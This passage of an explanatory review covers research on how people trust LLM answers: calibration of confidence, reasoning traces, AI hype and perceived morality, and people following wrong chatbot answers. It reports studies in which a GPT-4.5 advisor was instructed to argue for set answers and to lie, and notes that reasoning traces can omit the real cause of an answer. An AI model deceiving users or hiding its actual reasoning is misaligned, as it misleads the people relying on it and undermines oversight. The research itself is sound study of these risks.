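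Hedges can also be misleading. In November 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT first noted that the letters can mean different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT's hedge covered which meaning fit the context, but not whether the phrase it offered existed.

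### How sure readers become

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an LLM's wording how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence using probabilities that users don't see in an ordinary chat. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

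In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 of the models' answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence on two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so lower is better. Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

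| LLM and type of question | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors came mainly from overestimating the LLMs' accuracy. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was small. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

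The choice of questions may exaggerate how much people overestimate LLMs. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample, but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who correctly believed that it gets 85% of trivia questions right would have seemed to overestimate it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the selection hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51% before, 50% after), and people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2. The selection also doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

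The second experiment, with 179 new participants, tested more directly whether an assured tone convinces people. The researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For all three models, people's confidence rose with each step up in stated confidence. The data were more than 100 times as probable if the wording mattered as if it didn't, which is strong evidence. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence. In the longer ones, the models' reasons varied as well as their tone.

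By default, though, an LLM's wording doesn't reliably reflect its internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at replies whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores between 0.65 and 0.69.

Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers. With GPT-3.5, people trusted answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words) most, those with short explanations (34 words) less, and bare answers least. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues concluded that readers were processing the text shallowly and treating length as a sign of accuracy.

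Participants were too sure of the LLMs' answers, but it wasn't a mistake to follow them, because participants had no better source. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answers after seeing the AI's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Outside the study, the same overconfidence can do more harm, because a person who is 90% sure of an answer may not look it up or ask anyone else.

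All three LLMs are now old. If people's confidence has stayed about the same, more accurate models will have narrowed the calibration gap, but people may be no better at spotting the remaining errors. A newer experiment found a similar weakness with DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates the model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers judged 54% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

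### When an AI shows its reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it generates a long intermediate text before its final answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The model uses it to work through the problem, which often makes the answer more accurate. Some products show users the whole trace, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show a summary.

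Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display invites deference, which is adopting the AI's judgement in place of one's own. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. A trace may read like a person thinking aloud, stating assumptions, reconsidering them and drawing a conclusion. They argue that this makes the system seem capable of judging and reasoning, and therefore of taking over a difficult judgement from a person.

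People don't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose, so Lack and colleagues argue that an AI must do more than seem human for people to defer to it. Users must also see it as an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed to know that its word counts as a reason to believe. Lack and colleagues think AI gets this status both from machines' reputation for precision and objectivity and from appearing to understand and explain like a person. In a study they cite, some clinicians who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

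The authority is undeserved, in their view, if the trace doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Studies have found that traces don't always do so. An LLM might, for example, settle on an answer because of a hint in the question and then produce a derivation that never mentions the hint. A reader who takes the derivation for the real reason will misjudge when the model is likely to fail. Lack and colleagues also warn that users may generalise too far, for example by assuming that a system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. They recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

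Lack and colleagues concede that showing an AI's reasoning does not necessarily make people defer to it more, and that the evidence outside medicine is largely anecdotal. The medical evidence they cite is mixed. Many kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. But in experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, experienced doctors were better than lay people at resisting wrong advice that came with an LLM's explanation.

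The argument itself is also open to objection, because a chain of reasoning can be useful even if it does not faithfully record what happened inside the model. A reader can check an LLM's steps just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter, and a reader can easily follow each step. But this defence works only when the reader can check the steps, and a trace that ends in a date the model recalled gives the reader much less to test.

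Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of the dispute. They randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published figures.

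| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full trace instead of the answer alone raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about 2. People who saw the trace also judged more answers correctly. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the trace did little to help them catch errors. Arguments on both sides helped people catch more errors. These figures don't support the study's strong conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative, and make people accept answers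 regardless of whether they are right.

These findings are tentative because each group made only about 200 judgements. Overall accuracy differed by 6.6 points between people shown the trace and those shown only the answer, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The researchers also chose people who could not solve the problems. Traces and summaries seemed to help participants most when they were familiar with a problem, which fits the idea that visible reasoning is useful to people who can check it.

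People may not check an AI's reasoning even when they can. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers asked people to judge chains of reasoning that contained planted errors. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and those who trusted the model more tended to miss more errors. It is unclear whether trust led people to miss errors or missing errors led them to keep trusting the model.

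Kidd and Birhane complained that chatbots never pause or correct themselves, but full reasoning traces contain many hesitations and self-corrections. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to lay out traces visually, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others linked clearer layouts to greater trust, because they felt they understood the reasoning better. Most users see short summaries instead of full traces, and these could easily leave the hesitations out. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, summaries barely changed how often people accepted answers (58.5% with a summary and 57.3% without one).

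## Does hearing that AI is smarter than people make people trust it more?

People form expectations of an AI system before they read its answers, partly from what companies, journalists and researchers tell them about AI. In experiments, people who read about a more intelligent AI usually rate it as more trustworthy. They often rate it as more dangerous too, and there is little evidence that they follow its advice more.

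### Who says that AI is smarter than people

Some people who say that AI is or will be smarter than humans are selling it, while others are warning about it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point to marketing campaigns that present AI as better than humans at everything. They also cite Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and suggested in 2024 that AI would be smarter than humans by the end of 2025. As a warning, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that machines could come to exceed human intelligence, with catastrophic results, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a starker version of the argument in 2025. Whether these claims are true is a separate question from how they affect trust.

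Leiter and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 300,000 tweets and 150 scientific papers about ChatGPT from roughly its first two and a half months. Reactions on social media were mostly positive, and joy was the most common emotion, though it declined a little over the period while negative surprise grew. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, describe a similar shift from excitement and praise to worries about inaccuracy, misinformation and job losses. But tweets can't show whether hype made anyone trust ChatGPT more, because many of the people praising it had just tried it and may have been reporting what they saw.

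### What people expect of a more intelligent AI

To test whether such claims affect trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different ones. Myers and Everett did this in nine online studies, and report a total of 3,895 British participants. They describe the studies as preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In eight of the studies, participants rated AI on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with a midpoint of 4.

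Their first study, Pilot A, had 331 participants and came closest to testing the effect of hype. Half read that chatbots' ability to answer new questions was an unprecedented breakthrough and that, according to experts, AI was likely to become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human", perhaps sooner than people think. The other half read that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them and that AI could never become smart in the way humans are, except perhaps in a thousand years. Everyone then rated what AI would be like in the near future.

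People expected AI to be much more intelligent after reading the superhuman text than after reading the dismissive one (average ratings of 6.13 and 4.21). Trustworthiness ratings differed much less (3.80 and 3.26), while danger ratings differed about twice as much as trustworthiness ratings (5.08 and 4.05). Even after reading that AI would surpass humans, people on average rated its trustworthiness below the midpoint of the scale and rated it more dangerous than trustworthy.

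People can trust and fear the same system more, because the two ratings are about different things. A person might expect a superhuman AI to give excellent tax advice and also worry that somebody will use it to build a weapon. So fear of AI in general doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on its answers, and warnings that AI will soon outsmart everyone could even make those answers seem more authoritative. Pilot A can't test this, because both texts were about how intelligent AI would become, and neither was a warning about what it might do.

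Pilot A also had no group that read a neutral text or nothing at all, so the 0.54-point gap in trustworthiness could mean that the superhuman text raised trust, the dismissive text lowered it, or both. Participants rated the AI of the near future. Someone could expect future systems to be more trustworthy because they will make fewer mistakes, without trusting today's chatbots any more than before. The preregistration listed the trust analysis as exploratory, so it was not one of the study's main planned tests.

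Pilot B, with 374 participants, found a much larger difference. Participants read about OmegaAI, a fictional system whose developers said it could help design vaccines. In one version, independent experts tested it and found that in minutes it had proposed a promising vaccine similar to one that had taken scientists years to develop. In the other, its answers made almost no biological sense and named proteins that did not exist. The average trustworthiness rating was 4.63 for the successful system and 3.10 for the failed one.

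Myers and Everett acknowledge that this comparison mixes intelligence with doing good, because a vaccine saves lives. An equally intelligent AI that designed weapons might have been rated differently. The texts also said that experts had checked both systems and only one had passed, which gave participants good reason to trust it more, so the 1.53-point gap between the AI that worked and the one that made up proteins is not a sign of gullibility.

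### Where the gains in trust come from

The later studies left out the vaccine and described intelligence in general terms. In some, participants read about either an unintelligent or a highly intelligent AI. In others, they rated an AI, read that a technical breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. The table gives the average ratings for AI in the eight studies that used the seven-point scale.

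| Study | Less intelligent AI | More intelligent AI | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Will never match people | Will surpass people | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | Fails a vaccine test | Passes it | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | About as good as ChatGPT | Same AI, now superintelligent | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | No better than current AI, sometimes worse | Same AI, now superintelligent | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
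| Study 1a | Very low intelligence | Extremely high intelligence | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | Very low intelligence | Same AI, now superhuman | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | Poor at achieving its goals | Very good at achieving them | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | Poor at achieving its goals | Same AI, now superhuman | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trustworthiness across all their studies, but their supplement shows that trustworthiness fell slightly in Pilot C, by 0.18 points, though the statistical evidence was inconclusive. Even so, Pilot C is the study most like hearing that a chatbot you already know is superhuman. Participants began with an AI about as good as ChatGPT, learned that it had become superintelligent, and trusted it no more than before.

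Trustworthiness rose by 1.6 to 2 points in studies where the AI started out with very low intelligence, but by only about 0.4 in Pilot D, where it started at roughly the level of existing chatbots. One explanation is that people distrust an incompetent AI and trust a competent one, but trust a superhuman one only a little more. If so, advertisements that call an already capable chatbot superhuman might add little to trust. This explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing separate studies, which also differed in their wording. For instance, Pilot D described an AI that could act on its own, while Pilot C described one more like a chatbot.

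These figures describe what people think of imaginary systems. No participant received advice from OmegaAI or had to decide whether to follow it. In Study 1a, participants were asked to suppose that the experts' assessments of its intelligence were "entirely correct". People who see an advertisement can doubt it, so real claims of superhuman intelligence may have weaker effects. They could also have stronger effects, because people hear them for years rather than once.

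### From intelligence to good motives

Myers and Everett mainly wanted to know whether people think a more intelligent AI is also more moral, and they found in every study that people do. In Pilot A, for example, ratings of how moral AI would be rose from 2.57 to 3.20.

"Moral" can mean that an AI understands right and wrong, or that it is motivated to do what is right. Studies 2a, 2b and 3 measured the two separately. For moral understanding, participants rated whether the AI knew moral norms, could predict the good and bad effects of its actions and could justify them. For moral motivation, they rated its concern to avoid harm, its desire to help others and its fairness. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. A system that became more intelligent in this sense would be better at achieving its goals, but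 those goals could be good or bad.

Participants nevertheless expected the breakthrough to improve the AI's motives. In Study 2b, the breakthrough raised the AI's average rating for moral understanding from 2.22 to 4.73, and for moral motivation from 2.76 to 4.51. In Study 3, participants directly rated how much the breakthrough would change the AI, from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The average ratings were 19 for moral understanding, 14 for moral motivation, 18 for trustworthiness and 13 for danger.

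Among people in Study 3 who expected similar changes in moral understanding, those who expected a bigger improvement in motives also expected a bigger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected similar changes in motives, expecting greater moral understanding went with slightly less trust. This may be because a system that understands morality without caring about it sounds like a skilled manipulator. These are correlations between answers in the same survey, so they don't establish that beliefs about motives cause trust.

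Gabriel and colleagues distinguished competence trust from alignment trust, but people seem to treat claims that an AI is competent as a reason to believe it also has good motives towards them. Someone who asks a chatbot they've heard is brilliant which pension to choose might not wonder whether its maker profits from the answer.

### Why the inference is risky

The usual argument against inferring good motives from intelligence is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong defended. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For instance, getting better at persuading people makes an AI more useful to both a charity and a fraudster, but doesn't determine which of them it will serve.

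The thesis is compatible with intelligence and good behaviour going together in practice. More capable AI models do tend to agree more with human moral judgements, and Myers and Everett say this is largely because developers train them to. People who expect a smarter model to behave better may therefore be roughly right today, but for the wrong reason. If a company cut back on safety training, or someone removed its effects from a downloaded model, the model would still be intelligent but might behave worse. Myers and Everett worry that people who think smarter AI is automatically safer may stop demanding the work that makes it safe.

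Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some modern philosophers think that any rational being who recognises a moral reason must feel some motivation to act on it. If they are right, greater intelligence might lead an AI to better motives. Myers and Everett leave this dispute open, but argue that it is risky to infer better motives from greater intelligence while there are strong arguments against that inference.

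Participants may have had more sensible reasons for their ratings than Myers and Everett's term "moral illusion" implies. They may have assumed that anyone able to build such an advanced AI would also make it behave well. Myers and Everett think this is unlikely, because the text described the breakthrough as improving only the AI's intelligence. The measure of motives also partly measures skill, because one of its three questions asked about being unbiased and impartial, which takes skill as well as good will.

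Participants also didn't expect an AI with superhuman intelligence to be more moral than people. In Pilot A, those who read that AI would surpass human intelligence still expected it to be less moral than a human, and in Study 1a they rated the extremely intelligent AI as less moral than the average person. In Study 2a, they rated the highly intelligent AI's moral motivation as only equal to the average person's.

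Participants made the same inference about people. Some read about a man called Tom instead of an AI, and when a pill made Tom far more intelligent in Study 2b, his rating for moral motivation rose from 3.94 to 4.78. The AI's rating rose more, but it also started lower and had more room to improve. Tom and the AI differed most on trust. Tom's trustworthiness rating barely changed, from 4.29 to 4.48, while the AI's rose from 2.48 to 4.52, which made it about equal to Tom's.

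Research on enhanced humans found the opposite. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study in which people associated superhuman mental abilities gained through brain technology with immorality and with being less human. They suggest that changing a human brain may strike people as unnatural in a way that improving a machine does not. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the word "superhuman" always makes a good impression.

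### Expectations and experience

Participants in the studies by Myers and Everett did not use an AI. Other researchers have set people's expectations of an AI system and then had them use it, or use something they believed was an AI system.

At MIT, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot. Beforehand, they told some people that the chatbot cared about its users, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. People who thought the chatbot was caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although only the description differed. The effect was stronger with a chatbot based on an LLM than with a much simpler one. Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to believe the description, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative.

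This experiment shows that a few sentences can change how people experience the same AI. But those sentences were about the AI's motives, not its intelligence. The results would apply to claims of superhuman intelligence if people infer good motives from intelligence, as the British participants did, but the MIT researchers didn't test whether people make that inference.

Studies of an "AI placebo effect" go further by using no AI. Kosch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them. Those who believed this expected to do better, and they still expected this after they had finished. Kloft and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in which people had to tell letters apart quickly. Participants had high expectations whether they were told that the AI would improve their performance or make it worse.

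The result from Kloft and colleagues suggests that many people already expect AI to help them, perhaps because of years of favourable publicity or because AI tools have helped them before, but that one more description may not change their expectations much. In both studies, people judged how well they themselves would do with AI support, which is different from believing a chatbot's answer about a medicine.

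The best evidence on what people do comes from Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and the third presented them as companions that could connect with people. In the first experiment, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched one video or none, then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

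The companion video made LLMs seem to have more of a mind. On a seven-point scale, its viewers rated LLMs' thinking abilities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and their emotional abilities 2.15, compared with 1.62. But the video did not make people trust LLMs more. Trust in LLMs' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. Showing people what a system is useful for may increase trust more than making it seem human.

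Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on an AI. A new group of 604 people watched either one video or no video, and each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

| What people watched | Share of answers that matched Theta's |
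|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |

These differences are well within the margin of error, which was about 5 percentage points either way for each group. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. The machine video did make people more careful when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants.

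Using the AI also weakened the videos' influence. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' thinking abilities before working with Theta's replies gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. Ratings were lower by a similar amount after the tool video. This fits the idea that hype influences people most when they have little experience of a system, though Theta may have been unusually disappointing, since half of its replies contradicted themselves. None of the videos claimed that LLMs are smarter than people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of such claims.

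### Believing in AI and taking its advice

Some researchers have measured people's existing beliefs about AI instead of trying to change them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined whether people who credit LLMs with mental states trust them more. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with more emotions and feelings were slightly less likely to. Participants who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious were not more likely to accept its advice.

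This finding supports the hypothesis more than trust ratings do, because it is about whether people took advice. It also fits the video results, in which making LLMs seem more like companions strengthened people's belief that LLMs have feelings but didn't raise trust. But the finding can't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to follow its advice. People who have had many good answers from ChatGPT have reason both to think it's intelligent and to take its advice. Even if the belief is the cause, it may come from people's own use of ChatGPT rather than from publicity.

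Another explanation is that some people will believe almost any prediction. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then showed them predictions about how they would invest in future. The researchers had made up all the predictions but presented them as coming from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each one seemed.

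People who believed the astrological predictions more also tended to believe the AI's predictions more. On average, participants rated the AI's predictions as more valid than the astrological ones, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, and about as valid as those from the personality test. Participants who believed more in the paranormal also tended to rate the AI's predictions as more valid, by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation in paranormal belief. The increase was similar for positive attitudes to AI. A tendency to think analytically made no clear difference.

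Lee and colleagues conclude that belief in AI can resemble superstition, and they blame this partly on popular stories in which AI is all-knowing. The data don't show that such stories are the cause, because everyone received predictions from all three sources and nobody was assigned to read or avoid hype. Some people may simply rate everything highly. People who received negative predictions also rated them 1.19 points less valid than people who received positive ones, a larger difference than the one between AI and astrology. Predictions about someone's own character are also an unusual kind of AI answer. People readily believe vague, pleasant statements about themselves, and they might be harder to convince about a date or a drug dose.

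### News about AI and other science

One survey experiment seems to contradict the idea that impressive news about AI creates trust. In March and April 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani surveyed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel. Each person read three short excerpts about advances in language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots such as Replika that people date. The other half read about how babies learn language through rhythm, a possible mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each excerpt, they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

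People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. Women distrusted AI more than men did, relative to other science. The reasons seemed to differ by subject. Fear accounted for the largest share of the explained gap in language, lower excitement did in medicine, and doubts about the benefit to society did in relationships.

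Nikolova and Angrisani write that information about AI advances "decreases trust", but this holds only in comparison with other scientific news, because every participant read about some advance. If reading about GPT-4 raised trust in AI from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and people gave the research on babies a 4, the experiment would find lower trust in AI even though the news had increased it. So the result is evidence against the idea that people are especially impressed by anything labelled AI, but it doesn't show how claims of superhuman intelligence affect trust in a chatbot.

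The comparisons were also uneven, because the research on babies and brain chemistry was about how people work, while GPT-4 and Replika are products that someone might use. Trusting a finding about love means believing it is true, but trusting a chatbot as a romantic partner could also mean approving of it or feeling safe with it. Medicine offered the closest match, with two technologies that might help cancer patients, and the gap there was by far the smallest. Opinion polls also find widespread distrust of AI, but these general attitudes may differ from what people do with a particular answer.

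Researchers sometimes run experiments like these on synthetic personas, by instructing an LLM to respond as, say, a 60-year-old nurse who dislikes technology. Such a study is cheap and can produce thousands of responses, but it can't show whether hype makes people trust AI more. An LLM has learned from text in which people often write that it does, so its answers may repeat that belief whether or not it is true. Adding more personas doesn't fix this, because they all come from the same model and share its errors. A persona also has no health or money to lose by following bad advice.

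A better test would randomly split real people into three equal groups. Researchers would tell one group that the AI outperforms human experts, tell another only what the AI does, and tell the third nothing about it. All three groups would then see the same AI answers, some right and some wrong. If the superhuman claim led people to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, it would have made them rely on the AI more without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

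## Do people follow AI answers that are wrong?

People often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, and some give up their own correct answers to do so. In the experiments described here, the share of people who accepted a wrong answer ranged from 6% to 96%. The share depended on how sure people were beforehand, what they knew about the AI's record, and whether the AI argued for its answer or only stated it.

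### Trick problems and a rigged chatbot

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly rigged.

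In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a GPT-4o chat window that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the problems on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong.

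The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, and getting more wrong answers from it did not detectably lower their confidence. They scored about 51% on average across both kinds of problem, and the chatbot raised their confidence about twice as much as their accuracy.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that surrender happens when the AI's output "supersedes rather than supports the user's judgment".

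Shaw and Nave couldn't observe how much people scrutinised the chatbot's answers in their experiments. They counted it as surrender whenever someone followed a wrong answer, and as offloading whenever someone replaced a wrong answer with the right one. So a person who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the error was counted as surrendering, and a person who copied a right answer without checking it was not.

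The 79.8% figure comes from the first experiment alone. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, the figure is 73.2%, because people in the later experiments worked under different conditions. In the second, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right.

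| Experiment and condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or bonus | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

All these percentages leave out the problems on which people never opened the chat. If those are included, participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of the problems for which it would give a wrong answer. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all.

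The choice of problems also inflates the figures. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that tends to come to mind first, and Shaw and Nave did not record people's own answers before they opened the chat. Someone who thought of "10 cents" and then got the same answer from the chatbot therefore counts as following it.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. That 14-point loss is smaller than the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still left people slightly better off overall. If people used a chatbot with a different accuracy in the same way, it would raise their scores as long as it got more than about 36% of the problems right.

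Still, people relied on the chatbot more than they needed to, because they could have caught many of its errors. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding the two prices. Participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20% against 7% in the first experiment), and those with a bonus and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong ones. So some of the people who followed wrong answers probably could have spotted the errors but did not look for them.

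### Giving up "I don't know"

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or formal critique of Shaw and Nave's experiments. The closest independent evidence is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Most such questions have no tempting wrong answer, so people who followed the AI were probably not just agreeing with what they already thought.

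Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers asked about details that rarely appear in online text, and the LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, but those who could ask the AI declined only 6% of the time. In a repeat experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the third experiment, people without AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. People with AI were right 10% of the time but rated their confidence at 76.

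Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering earned money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People without AI answered too readily, since they were right 33% of the time but declined only 21% of the questions. People with AI were right just 17% of the time and declined only 2%. The money made them ask the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4.

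In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries that some search engines show. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. This drop therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to answer after consulting it, just as they would after looking the film up. That expectation was also reasonable, because when the researchers tried GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

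The experiments also compared AI help with no help. A search result or a friend's guess might have made people just as willing to answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to explain away, although it too would be smaller with questions the AI could answer.

### An advisor with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that recorded people's answers before they saw the AI's, which neither set of experiments above did. The four experiments also gave people several chances to learn whether the AI was reliable.

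Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool. (It goes down.) The researchers chose hard questions, and in a pretest students got only 47% right, about as many as they would by guessing.

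Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped. In their instructions to participants, the researchers did not identify the advisor as an LLM, but they warned that it might not always be correct and told people to think critically.

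In the first four discussions, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others got no feedback.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Switched if the advisor had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
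|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the one they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
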